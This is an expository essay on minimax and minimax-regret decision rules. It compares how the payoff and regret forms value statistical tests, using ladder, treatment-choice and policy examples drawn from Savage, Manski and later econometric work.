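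A test has value only if the alternative is better in every state where the cautious option is at its worst. A single exception, however unlikely, makes every test worthless because the payoff form ignores probabilities.

Such exceptions are easy to find. For example, a health ministry may have to decide whether to use a new vaccine during an outbreak. Doing nothing could be disastrous, as it could for the rescuer, but the number of deaths without the vaccine depends on how far the outbreak spreads, not on whether the vaccine would have worked. If the outbreak spreads, doing nothing is therefore just as bad whether the vaccine is harmful or effective. If the ministry can't rule out that the outbreak will spread and the vaccine is harmful, the theorem of Montiel Olea and colleagues applies, and rejecting the vaccine is optimal under the payoff form whatever the trials show.

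In the rescue, the test had value because the blame for discarding the ladder, and therefore the payoff, depended on the ladder's condition. The same was true of returning the batch. In many decisions, however, rejecting something untried has the same result whether or not it would have worked.

Whether the payoff form ignores evidence also depends on which states the chooser lists. Manski describes this list as ultimately subjective, an expression of what the planner believes could occur. Two owners with the same ladder and the same test could act differently because only one had thought of the gutter. A Bayesian who thought of it could give it a probability of one in a million and still follow the test. An owner using the payoff form must either leave it off the list or let it determine the choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues judge that, with the sets of states found in real decisions,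 ignoring data is a more serious concern for the payoff form than for the regret form.

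## How does the regret form use test results, and at what price?

Under the payoff form, even a perfect test could not help the ladder's owner, because replacing the ladder already guaranteed as much as any strategy could. Under the regret form, a perfect test helps whenever the best choice without a test might be a mistake, because someone who knows the state has no regret. An imperfect test is not guaranteed to help, but it helps a great deal in the ladder example.

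### The ladder in regrets

The best available payoff is −1 if the ladder is defective and 1 if it is sound. Using a defective ladder yields 9 less than the best payoff, and replacing a sound one yields 2 less.

| Regret | Ladder is defective | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0 | 2 |
| Use | 9 | 0 |

Without a test, an owner who uses the ladder with probability q has an expected regret of 9q if it is defective and 2(1 − q) if it is sound. The two are equal when q is 2/11, and the largest expected regret is then about 1.64. Suppose the owner has the test that passes 95% of sound ladders and 5% of defective ones, and uses the ladder with probability p after a pass and never after a failure. The expected regret is then 0.45p if the ladder is defective and 2 − 1.9p if it is sound, and the two are equal when p is about 0.85.

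| Strategy | Expected regret if defective | Expected regret if sound | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always use | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Use with probability 2/11, untested | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Use only if it passes | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Use with probability 0.85 if it passes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The test lowers the largest regret from 1.64 to 0.38, so it is worth about 1.25 to the owner, who would pay nothing for it under the payoff form. The expected payoffs are the same in both forms, but the regret form also counts the gain the owner misses by throwing away a sound ladder.

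Under the regret form, the choice also depends on the size of the stakes. An owner who hadn't tested the ladder would use it more than 99% of the time if the loss from a fall were 1.01 instead of 10, or if the job were worth 1,000 instead of 1. Neither change made any difference under the payoff form.

More testing helps further, as long as the errors are independent.

| Runs of the test | When the owner uses the ladder | Largest regret |
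|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% of the time | 1.64 |
| 1 | After 85% of passes | 0.38 |
| 2 | After two passes, and 17% of the time after one | 0.16 |
| 3 | After three passes, and 85% of the time after two | 0.06 |

### Gains and losses that no choice can change

Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state, as the insurer's payment for defective batches does, leaves regret unchanged because the best payoff and the chosen one rise equally. It also raises every strategy's expected payoff in that state by the same amount, so the value of a test does not change either.

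In Savage's example of a tax and a bonus, this decides whether a person looks at the evidence. The person has three coins, either two pennies and a dime or one penny and two dimes. They must say whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, and a wrong answer costs 8. They may first pay 1 to look at one coin. Whatever they answer, they also pay a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receive a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

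Under the regret form, the tax and bonus drop out. A person who doesn't look does best to toss a coin, for an expected regret of 4. Looking at a coin picked at random and naming the other kind is wrong only when the person happens to pick the odd coin, which is one time in three. The expected regret is then 8/3 plus the fee, or about 3.67, so the person pays to look. (Picking at random is essential. Someone who always looks at the first coin gains nothing, because the first coin may be the odd one.)

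Under the payoff form, the tax determines the choice. Answering "penny" without looking yields −10 if the odd coin is a penny and 12 if it is a dime. No strategy can guarantee more than −10, so the person answers "penny" and doesn't look at the coins. Without the tax and bonus, the same person would have paid to look.

### Choosing a treatment from an estimate

Most of the recent work on the regret form concerns choices between treatments or policies. In the simplest case, a planner has an estimate of how much better a new treatment is than the old one. The estimate is normally distributed around the true benefit Δ, with a known standard error s, the typical size of its error. Under the regret form, the planner adopts the new treatment if the estimate is positive and otherwise keeps the old one.

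If the new treatment is better, this rule goes wrong when the estimate happens to fall below zero. Writing d for Δ/s and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the expected regret is

s × d × Φ(−d)

Expected regret is the size of the treatment's true benefit multiplied by the probability of missing it. As the benefit grows, missing it does more harm but becomes less likely. Expected regret is largest, at about 0.17 standard errors, when the true benefit is about 0.75 standard errors and the planner chooses wrongly 23% of the time. The same holds for harmful treatments, with the signs reversed.

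Medical researchers and regulators usually demand stronger evidence. Under a common convention, they recommend a new treatment only if its estimated effect is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, so that a treatment with no effect has a 5% chance of being recommended.

| True benefit (standard errors) | Regret of adopting if the estimate is positive | Regret of adopting only if it exceeds 1.645 |
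|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.26 |

The stricter rule protects patients from harmful treatments, reducing the largest regret in those cases from 0.17 to about 0.008. But it raises the largest regret from missing a good treatment to 0.84, roughly a hundred times the largest regret from a harmful one. A planner who prefers the stricter rule must think that harm from a new treatment is far worse than the same harm from withholding it.

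In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) objects to the convention on these grounds and cites an early COVID-19 trial in China. Of 99 patients given lopinavir and ritonavir, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The 95% confidence interval ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths with the drugs to 5.7 more. Because it included zero, the researchers reported observing no benefit. A doctor who followed the regret form and considered only deaths would have used the drugs. The interval implies a standard error of about 5.9 points, so the largest expected regret from following the regret form was about one death per 100 patients, compared with about five from waiting for statistical significance.

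A much larger British trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. Doctors who had followed the first trial would have gained nothing, but they would have lost little apart from side effects, because choosing between two equally good treatments involves no regret. The rule guarantees only that the expected loss from its mistakes is small.

Manski prefers regret to raw payoffs for what it measures as well as for how it treats trial results. A rule's largest regret is the most a planner could lose by not knowing the truth, so a rule with a small largest regret is close to the best in every state.

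This also suggests a way to decide how large a trial should be. The MSLT-II trial enrolled 1,939 melanoma patients to compare removing their lymph nodes with observing them. Its designers accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-percentage-point difference in survival, which implies an expected regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep expected regret within that limit, assuming that the swelling surgery can cause reduces a patient's welfare by a fifth.

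In some trials, choosing the treatment with the better average result only approximates the regret form's rule. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, worked out exact rules and found that they are close to this approximation in many cases but can differ considerably in small samples and under some trial designs.

Lopsided stakes are another reason not to copy the data mechanically. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) considers a doctor who can either watch a patient or treat them aggressively, and has seen what happened to just one similar patient. Suppose that watching has a value of 1 if the patient stays healthy and 0 if they fall ill, while treatment has a value of ½ either way. If the doctor treats only when the earlier patient fell ill, the largest regret is 1/16, compared with ¼ for tossing a coin and ½ for always making the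 same choice. Even one observation can therefore greatly reduce the largest regret. But if treatment has a value of only 0.1, the same rule has a largest regret of about 0.20, twice that of always watching. The doctor can then minimize the largest regret by discounting the observation rather than ignoring it. Treating with probability 1/3 if the earlier patient fell ill, and otherwise watching, reduces the largest regret to about 0.07.

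### How much data to buy

Savage's main defence of the regret form was that observations are often cheap compared with what is at stake. The normal case shows how far this goes. Suppose a decision affects N people, each observation costs c, and n observations give a standard error of k/√n for the benefit per person. Including the cost of the data, the largest regret is

0.17Nk/√n + cn

which is smallest when

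n = (0.085Nk / c)^(2/3)

If the decision affects a thousand times as many people, the planner should collect a hundred times as much data, and the largest regret per person falls to a tenth of its previous value. Savage was thinking particularly of scientific research, because people may benefit from an important observation for generations.

A planner can also look at a first study and then decide whether to pay for another, rather than fixing the amount of data in advance. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) works out what the regret form recommends in this case. The planner adopts the policy if the first estimate is more than τ standard errors above zero, rejects it if the estimate is more than τ standard errors below, and otherwise pays for a second study and decides on the combined results. If the second study is prohibitively expensive,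 τ is zero and the planner acts on the first estimate alone. As the price falls towards zero, τ rises without limit.

This turns the usual standard of statistical significance into a test of whether to stop collecting data, and the standard is justified only if more data would be very cheap. Epanomeritakis and Viviano find that a threshold of 1.96, which corresponds to the 5% level in a two-sided test, is right only if a second study of equal precision costs about 0.15% of the first study's standard error, measured in units of welfare. If the standard error is worth $1 million, the second study would have to cost about $1,500, or about $70,000 if it would settle the matter completely.

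One proposal is for researchers to report the A-value, the price at which the planner would be indifferent between deciding now and buying a second study. It rises with the p-value, so a second study is worth more when the existing evidence is weaker. Unlike the p-value, it also depends on the stakes. If two programmes have the same p-value but the estimated effect of one has ten times the standard error, that programme has ten times the A-value, because the loss from a mistake about it could be ten times as large.

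Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied this to 42 studies of programmes that give people cash. For a programme costing $10 million, the median A-value was only about $3,500, but the mean was about $310,000 because a few programmes had very uncertain effects. If each study cost $500,000, the planner would order a second study for only three of the programmes. These calculations leave out what people lose while waiting for a good programme, an omission they consider reasonable only when the delay is short compared with the programme's life.

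### Peter and Paul

Maximum regret can be small even when no one has learned the truth. Savage showed this with a version of the rule for groups, in which people with different opinions take the place of the states. Each person's regret is how much worse they consider the group's choice than the one they think best. The group picks the option that minimizes the largest regret.

Peter and Paul must jointly bet on whether a majority of a large electorate voted for or against a proposal. Peter is certain that 55% voted for it, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against it. If a lost bet counts as a regret of 1, the best they can do without evidence is to toss a coin, which gives each an expected regret of 0.5. Suppose they can first look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots, and they agree in advance to bet on whichever side wins the sample. Each then sees only about a 0.0008 chance of losing,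 so the largest expected regret falls from 0.5 to about 0.0008.

Neither has changed his mind, and no sample could change it, since both are certain. Each agreed to the plan because he expected the ballots to settle the decision in his favor. Savage also considered a case where each allows one chance in ten billion that the other is right. After seeing the sample, whoever is wrong still has only about a 50% chance of giving the truth a probability of at least 5%.

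The example is a strong argument for agreeing on a test beforehand, because people who could never agree on the facts can still agree on a procedure, and the bet will almost certainly be right. But it also shows a weakness in using maximum regret to measure evidence. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti pointed out to Savage that Peter and Paul could settle the bet by playing tennis instead. If each is sure that he is much the better player, the largest regret is again very small, even though the match would provide no information about the election. In the group version, then, a test can have a high value just because everyone is overconfident about its result. The ladder's owner avoids this problem as long as the pass rates are correct, since they don't depend on anyone's opinion about the ladder.

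Savage had other doubts about the group rule. It gives an opinion the same weight whether one member holds it or a hundred do, and members can gain by misreporting their beliefs. He also thought it a serious objection that either Peter or Paul would probably want to break the agreement after seeing the sample, particularly when the "group" is a whole scientific field whose members never agreed to anything.

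### Options that nobody chooses

Regret compares each option with the best one available in each state, so adding an option can change the choice among the others even if the person doesn't take the new one. This can happen with only two states and no randomising.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
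| b | 6 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| c | −10 | 20 | – | 16 |

The person picks b when only a and b are available. Adding c raises the best payoff in state 2 from 10 to 20, which adds 10 to the regret of both a and b in that state. b's regret is now largest in state 2, so the person switches to a.

Randomising does not remove the problem. If c's payoffs were −100 and 16 instead, a person who could randomise would never choose c, but having it available would raise their probability of choosing a from 5/11 to 1.

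The same thing can change how a person responds to a test. Suppose someone offers the ladder's owner money to perform a stunt on it, which would pay 5 if the ladder is sound and −100,000 if it is defective. The owner never performs the stunt, but the offer raises the regret of replacing a sound ladder from 2 to 6 and the regret of merely using one from 0 to 4. With the 95% test, the owner now uses the ladder after every pass and after 42% of failures, whereas before the offer they never used it after a failure.

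The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, in a passage that Manski quotes. Chernoff thought that, under a reasonable criterion, an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The payoff form satisfies it, since an option's lowest payoff does not depend on which other options are available.

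Savage agreed that it would be absurd to tell a butcher that, since there are geese, you will have duck instead of chicken. But he defended the regret form as a rule of thumb for people who cannot say which option is best, because they reject personal probabilities or find their own too vague to use. Nobody, he replied, had claimed that it selects the best option. Someone who ranked options consistently and also followed Savage's other principles would practically have such probabilities already. He found the behaviour quite natural in the group version, where a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose was available.

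Manski replies that consistency of this kind has no value in itself, and that breaking the rule matters only if it makes someone worse off. When the regret form picks a single option, no other option dominates it, and when it allows several, at least one of them is generally undominated. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that such axioms cannot be judged apart from the context of the choice.

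This answers the charge that the regret form leads people into certain losses, but not the charge about the stunt. Using the ladder after 42% of failures is undominated, because it does slightly better than a more cautious strategy if the ladder is sound, but few people would think that a good enough reason to do it. Savage's reply concedes more and is easier to accept, though it leaves the user of the rule to decide which options belong on the list. Anyone who can add options to that list can influence the decision, even by adding ones they know will be rejected.

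Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, tried to repair the rule with an iterated version. The iterated version meets eight requirements for a rational criterion in decision problems that satisfy certain conditions, and Nordbrock gave examples to show that those conditions are needed.

### Coin tosses and shifting worst cases

After a single pass, the ladder's owner still throws it away 15% of the time, because of a coin toss rather than anything the test showed. Savage had two replies to complaints of this kind. First, avoiding the coin usually adds little to the largest regret. An owner who simply follows the test has a largest regret of 0.45 instead of 0.38. Second, detailed evidence often makes the coin unnecessary. An owner who measures how far the ladder bends under a weight can pick a cut-off that balances the two regrets exactly.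 The planner with a normally distributed estimate can do the same, and so never needs to randomise.

Randomising is harder to avoid when even unlimited data would not settle the question. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, studies a government that has built schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso, choosing those with the highest scores, and must decide whether to build in villages that scored lower. Data from villages near the cut-off give only limited information about villages further away. Yata finds that the regret form gives a definite answer if the range of benefits that would remain possible even with unlimited data is small compared with the random error in the data, and otherwise requires randomising. In this case, under plausible assumptions, it gave the definite answer that building in the highest-scoring fifth of the remaining villages was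 not worth the cost.

Missing data can have a similar effect. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, finds that a planner who does not know how some patients fared minimises the largest regret by randomising between two rules. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* (Stoye, 2007) finds that the regret form divides patients between two undominated treatments, but may give every patient the same treatment when there are three or more.

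To randomise as the owner does, a Bayesian would, oddly, need a starting belief that changes with the number of test runs planned. A Bayesian tosses a coin only when two options are exactly tied, so we can work out what belief would produce the owner's strategy. With no test planned, the Bayesian would have to think the ladder has an 82% chance of being sound. With one run planned, the figure is 19%, with two it is 82% again, and with three it is 19%. These are the chances before any result comes in, so nothing about the ladder explains the changes. They occur because the regret form guards against whichever beliefs would make the planned test least helpful, and those beliefs depend on the test.

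A defender can say that the owner holds none of these beliefs and only wants to limit the largest regret. But the rule may then do worse in most states to do slightly better in a few. For example, with a large sample, the minimax guess about a coin's chance of heads beat the plain proportion only when the coin was nearly fair. The objection is most serious when the person has good reason to think those few states are unlikely.

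In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature for economists, Opocher (2026) points out that the states that determine the largest regret are often extreme and implausible in practice, and that data may rule them out after the planner has already chosen a rule to guard against them. Opocher suggests that planners could recalculate the worst case after seeing the data, using only the states that remain possible.

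Opocher also stresses that the guarantee covers the procedure, not the recommendation it produces. The owner's 0.38 is an average over all possible test results. If a defective ladder passes and the owner climbs it, the regret is 9.

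## Can the regret form ignore evidence too?

Savage thought that only the payoff form could lead a person to ignore extensive evidence. In 1992 Parmigiani disputed this with an example in which a test is worthless under the regret form but not under the payoff form. Sadler defended the regret form in a paper that first circulated in 2012. Adding a third state to the ladder example shows what they disagree about.

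### A defect that the test misses

Suppose some ladders have a hidden defect, such as a crack inside a rail. A ladder with this defect always passes the test, but the owner who climbs it falls just as hard.

| | Ordinary defect | Hidden defect | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of replacing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Regret of using | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Chance of passing the test | 5% | 100% | 95% |

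Without a test, the owner still uses the ladder with probability 2/11, and the largest expected regret is still 1.64. When there were only two states, the test cut this to 0.38. Now let p be the probability that the owner uses the ladder after a pass, and f the probability after a failure. The expected regrets are

- ordinary defect: 9(0.05p + 0.95f)
- hidden defect: 9p
- sound: 2(1 − 0.95p − 0.05f)

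All three regrets equal 1.64 when p and f are both 2/11, so an owner who wants a lower maximum must reduce all three at once. Reducing the regret for a hidden defect requires lowering p. The regret for a sound ladder then falls only if f rises by more than 19 times the cut in p, while the regret for an ordinary defect falls only if f rises by less than a nineteenth of that cut. No strategy meets both conditions, so any change from 2/11 raises the largest regret. The owner therefore uses the ladder 18% of the time whether it passes or fails, and would pay nothing for the test.

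This is because Nature can mix the two defects. If 18 out of 19 defective ladders have the hidden kind, defective ladders pass 95% of the time, the same rate as sound ones. The test result is then no evidence about whether the ladder is safe.

Running the test twice, independently, lowers the largest regret slightly, from 1.64 to 1.51. Strangely, the owner then always uses the ladder after one pass and one failure, but only 17% of the time after two passes. This is because a sound ladder fails one run in 20 and a ladder with a hidden defect never fails, so a failure is evidence against the hidden defect.

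A better remedy is a test that catches some of the hidden defects.

| Hidden defects that pass | Chance of using the ladder after a pass | After a failure | Largest regret | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.64 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.25 |

The test has some value whenever ladders with hidden defects pass it less often than sound ladders do. But even if it catches half of the hidden defects, it is worth less than a fifth of what it would be worth if it caught both kinds of defect equally well.

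### Why three states are enough

Parmigiani proved that the regret form can ignore evidence in any table with at least three states. For a choice between two options, there is always some experiment that makes the minimax rule ultrapessimistic, whether the table lists payoffs or regrets.

With two options and at least three states, some informative test is always worthless. Without a test, Nature can hold the chooser to their best guarantee by mixing at most two states. Suppose a test reveals whether a third state holds but cannot distinguish those two. If Nature keeps to the same mixture, the chooser learns nothing useful and can guarantee no more than before. With only two states, each favouring a different option, every informative test has some value under the regret form, because it distinguishes the two states.

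The number of options matters too. Suppose a person must guess which of three boxes holds a prize, and a wrong guess has a regret of 1. Without a test, the best they can do is guess at random, for an expected regret of 2/3. A test that reveals only whether the prize is in the third box lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1/2. The test helps because the minimax regret of 2/3 depends on all three states being possible. If there were a fourth state, at least one of the four would not be needed to produce the minimax regret, and a test that revealed only whether that state held would not lower it.

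Parmigiani's other point is that the regret form may ignore a test that the payoff form uses. To illustrate this with the rescue ladder, suppose the maker pays 20 to everyone who owns a ladder with the hidden defect, whether or not they climb it.

| Payoff | Ordinary defect | Hidden defect | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | −1 | 19 | −6 |
| Use | −10 | 10 | 1 |

The hidden defect is now never the worst case for payoffs, so an owner who follows the payoff form responds to the test as in the original rescue, using the ladder after 70% of passes. The maker's payment cancels out when regret is calculated. Using a ladder with either defect has a regret of 9, discarding a sound one has a regret of 7, and Nature can mix the defects as before. An owner who follows the regret form therefore uses the ladder 44% of the time after either result, and the largest regret stays at 3.94. Savage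 saw it as an advantage of the regret form that a tax or bonus does not affect the choice, but here the same feature leads the owner to ignore a test.

### What a perfect test is worth

Sadler replied that the two forms still differ in an important way. Some tables make every experiment worthless under the payoff form, but under the regret form one can always devise a hypothetical experiment worth paying for.

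A perfect test is such an experiment because it removes all the regret that the chooser could not avoid without it. That regret is zero only if one option is best in every state, and then no test could improve the choice.

| Problem | Value of a perfect test, payoff form | Value of a perfect test, regret form |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, with or without the hidden defect | 0 | 1.64 |
| Predicting a coin toss | 0 | 0.25 |
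| Batch of goods | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Batch of goods, with a possible fire | 0 | 2.67 |
| Rescue, with a gutter that might break | 0 | 3.94 |

The test does not have to be perfect to have value. If it points to the wrong option at most a fraction ε of the time in each state, an owner who follows it has an expected regret of at most 9ε. Any test of the ladder that is wrong less than 18% of the time in all three states therefore has value. The original test fails this condition because it is wrong about every hidden defect. Under the payoff form, no level of accuracy would give the test value.

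Sadler's other argument is that Bayesians, too, will never pay for some relevant experiments. A Bayesian who thinks a sound ladder and an ordinary defect equally likely would pay for the original test only if they gave the hidden defect a probability below about 7.5%. Above that, they wouldn't climb the ladder even if it passed.

This argument gives less support to the regret form. The Bayesian refuses the test because they believe the hidden defect is fairly common, and figures from the manufacturer could change their mind. If they thought the defect affected one ladder in a thousand, they would pay up to 0.72 for the test, almost as much as if the defect did not exist. An owner who follows the regret form would pay nothing for it, whether the defect affects one ladder in ten or one in a billion.

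### Evidence from another country

If ladders with hidden defects passed exactly as often as sound ones, no number of runs would distinguish them. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data would leave more than one answer possible. The policy maker who has estimates only from other countries is in this position. Qiu and Stoye (2026) give the simplest version in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*. The policy maker sees one estimate of a policy's effect abroad, with standard error σ, and knows that the effect at home differs from the true effect abroad by at most k.

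Suppose the effect abroad is zero. The effect at home could then be k or −k, and the estimates would look the same in both cases. A policy maker who adopts the policy with probability e has an expected regret of k(1 − e) if the policy helps and ke if it harms. The larger of these is at least k/2, so every strategy has a largest regret of at least k/2, however precise the estimate.

Adopting whenever the estimate is positive gives exactly k/2 at this point. Now suppose the effect abroad is slightly negative, at −x. The effect at home could still be as high as k − x, but the policy maker rejects the policy more than half the time, and the expected regret is

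(k − x) × Φ(x/σ)

As x rises from zero, the benefit at stake shrinks but the chance of missing it grows. If k is more than σ√(π/2), or about 1.25 standard errors, the growing chance matters more and the regret rises above k/2. This is where the regret form stops recommending the simple cutoff. Below that point, the policy maker does best to follow the sign of the estimate and ignore the possible difference between the countries altogether. Above it, they must soften their response by randomising. One optimal strategy is to adopt with probability

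(estimate + k\*) / 2k\*

for estimates between −k\* and k\*, to adopt for certain above that range, and to reject below it. The value of k\* is the positive solution of k\* = k(1 − 2Φ(−k\*/σ)). It is always less than k. It comes close to k when the estimate is precise and shrinks towards zero as k falls towards 1.25 standard errors.

The table shows the case where k is 10 percentage points.

| Standard error | Largest regret if the policy maker follows the sign | Smallest achievable | Estimates that call for randomising |
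|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.3 | 9.3 | None |
| 20 | 6.2 | 6.2 | None |
| 10 | 5.1 | 5.1 | None |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | −9.4 to 9.4 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 5.0 | −10 to 10 |

Under the regret form, a larger foreign study has no value once the standard error falls to about 8 points, because the largest regret is already at its minimum of 5. Someone who follows the sign of the estimate does worse as the study improves, because they become more certain of an answer that may not apply at home.

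If effects can be arbitrarily large, the policy maker still uses the estimate, because ignoring it and tossing a coin would risk unlimited regret. But if they know the effect at home is no more than 10 points in either direction, a coin toss also keeps expected regret to at most 5 points, so the regret form allows them to ignore the study.

In *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023) observe that whenever randomising is optimal, Nature's worst case sets the effect abroad at zero, so the data carry no information about whether the policy helps at home. Nature also makes the evidence uninformative for the ladder's owner, by mixing the defects. Kitagawa and colleagues propose minimising the largest expected squared regret instead. Nature then has to set the effect abroad above or below zero, which makes the estimate informative again. The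 drawback is that the policy maker always randomises, even if the two countries are certain to be alike. In that case, if the estimate were 1.645 standard errors above zero, they would give the policy to about 98% of people.

The regret form also does not always pick a single strategy. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the range left open by the data is wide enough, infinitely many strategies tie for the smallest maximum regret. Among these, every strategy that responds to the data in the natural direction, through a single weighted sum of the estimates, randomises for some results. Admissibility does not help to choose among the tied strategies because, in this setting, no strategy dominates any other.

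These strategies can lead to different choices. Suppose k is 10, the standard error is 1 and the estimate is 12, so the effect at home is very probably positive. The strategy described above always adopts the policy. Another optimal strategy, which Stoye had found earlier, rejects it 6.5% of the time. Montiel Olea and colleagues favour the first because it randomises over the smallest range of estimates. In many cases it also has a lower worst-case regret for most values of the effect abroad, even though the overall maximum is the same.

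The regret form can come close to a definite choice even when the data leave the better option uncertain. Qiu and Stoye show this by applying the theory to a Colombian university subsidy for poor students with high test scores. The government later raised the score that students needed. Data from students near the old threshold suggested that this would lose about $6,350 for each student excluded, with a standard error of about $1,100. The data could not show how far the subsidy's effect changes as scores rise. Qiu and Stoye therefore tried nine combinations of the size of the increase and the possible change in the effect. In five, the regret form left the threshold unchanged. In the other four, its probability of raising the threshold was between 11% and 24% in three cases and about 6% in one.

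### Several targets at once

So far the choice has been between two options. A central bank has to decide how far to move interest rates, and it cares about both unemployment and inflation. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies a policy maker who sets one or more instruments to hit one or more targets, using noisy estimates of what each instrument does. The loss is the sum of the squared misses. The paper proves that with at least two targets and two instruments, if the policy maker cannot rule out small effects, the only solution under the regret form is to leave every instrument alone, whatever the estimates are.

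For example, suppose two outcomes both need to rise by 1, so doing nothing has a loss of 2. One unit of the first instrument changes the outcomes by 1 and −1, and one unit of the second changes them by 1.01 and −0.99. Someone who knew this could set the instruments at −100 and 100 and hit both targets. But if the second instrument's effects were 0.99 and −1.01, the same settings would lower both outcomes by 1 and raise the loss to 8. Doing nothing has a regret of 2 in either case, because an informed person could have reached a loss of zero. Noisy estimates can hardly separate the two cases, so a policy maker who tries to reduce the regret in one risks a larger regret in the other.

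A biased estimate can cause the same problem with one target and one instrument. If the bias could be positive or negative, an effect of θ and an effect of −θ can produce identical data when θ is small. With a target of 1 and a setting of a, the squared misses are (1 − θa)² and (1 + θa)², which average 1 + θ²a². Doing nothing has a regret of 1 in both cases, so any other response to those data has a larger regret in at least one of them. This holds however small the possible bias is.

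Both arguments rely on an informed person being free to use enormous settings when effects are tiny, which few central banks would consider. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf prefer an older rule to doing nothing. The rule responds to the estimates, but less so when they are noisy. With one instrument and normally distributed errors, its worst expected loss is about 10% higher than that of doing nothing, and with two instruments it is at most 87% higher. But the policy maker does much better under this rule when the estimates are good. They conclude that worst-case loss or regret cannot be the only basis for choosing a policy rule, except perhaps when the policy maker already knows a lot about the effects.

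### When only a quantile matters

A doctor may care more about the median patient, or the worst-off tenth, than about the average. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023, revised January 2026) apply the regret form to a quantile of an outcome that ranges from 0 to 1. If the doctor has a sample of patients for each of two treatments, every strategy has a largest regret of 1, the highest possible. The regret form therefore permits every strategy, including ignoring the sample.

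If the doctor already knows the relevant quantile for the existing treatment, the regret form still gives no reason to look at data on the new one. When the known quantile is above ½, the only optimal strategy is never to use the new treatment. When it is below ½, always using the new treatment is optimal, and when it is exactly ½, every strategy is. (These results leave out the 100% quantile, the best possible outcome, for which any strategy that sometimes uses each treatment is optimal. A coin toss would do.)

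This happens because a quantile can jump when probabilities barely change. Suppose treatment A always fails and treatment B fails 49.99% of the time, so the median outcome is 0 for A and 1 for B. The doctor tries each on ten patients, picks the one with more successes, and tosses a coin if they tie. The doctor picks A only when all ten of B's patients fail and the coin lands the wrong way, which happens less than once in 2,000 trials. These rare mistakes still push the overall failure rate just above 50%, so the median outcome falls from 1 to 0 and the regret is 1. The same mistakes lower the average outcome by about one success per 4,000 patients.

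This is better evidence against that use of quantiles than against regret. Guggenberger and colleagues combine the luck of the sample with the luck of the patient before taking the quantile. They discuss alternatives and do not claim that their method is generally best. In the original two-state ladder example, luck affects only the test result, and an owner who uses the ladder only if it passes has a median regret of zero in both states.

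### How much of Savage's contrast survives

The hidden defect proves that Savage was wrong to think the regret form is immune to ignoring evidence. He was right about his own examples, though, and the difference between the two forms matters in practice. An owner who follows the regret form and finds a test worthless can look for another that catches the defects the first one misses. Under the payoff form, the owner of Savage's ladder has no reason to look, because no test could be good enough.

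The evidence from realistic problems is mixed. Montiel Olea and colleagues thought that, in real decisions, ignoring data was a greater danger for the payoff form than for the regret form. Their example of evidence from abroad supports this, since a large enough estimate determines the choice under the regret form. The result on several targets is harder to reconcile with that view, because it comes from a model that economists use for actual policy. But the paper's own application, to American monetary policy, has only one instrument, and its theorem about regret requires two.

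The regret form is most prone to ignoring evidence when people list every way a test could mislead them. A careful owner can nearly always think of a defect that the test would miss, and once it is listed, the regret form gives them no way to treat it as unlikely.

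## Does it help to limit which probabilities are taken seriously?

A Bayesian can treat a hidden defect as unlikely, but only by giving it an exact probability. Another kind of rule suits people who have some idea of the probabilities but can't settle on one number. They keep a *set of probabilities*, containing every assignment they are unwilling to rule out, and judge each strategy by the assignment that is worst for it:

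max over strategies of min over P in the set of the expected payoff under P

Statisticians call this rule Gamma-minimax, after the Greek letter they use for the set. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe its two extremes. If the set contains a single probability assignment, the rule is the Bayesian rule. If it contains every possible assignment, the rule is the payoff form, because the worst assignment for any strategy is then the one that makes its worst state certain. A regret version works the same way but uses the largest expected regret over the set.

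Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, showed which preferences lead to this rule. Standard theory requires that if a person prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option never reverses the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a certain payoff. They also assume that a person who is indifferent between two options never considers a mixture of them worse than either. Together with some more routine conditions, these axioms imply that the person acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities, and that the person's choices determine this set uniquely.

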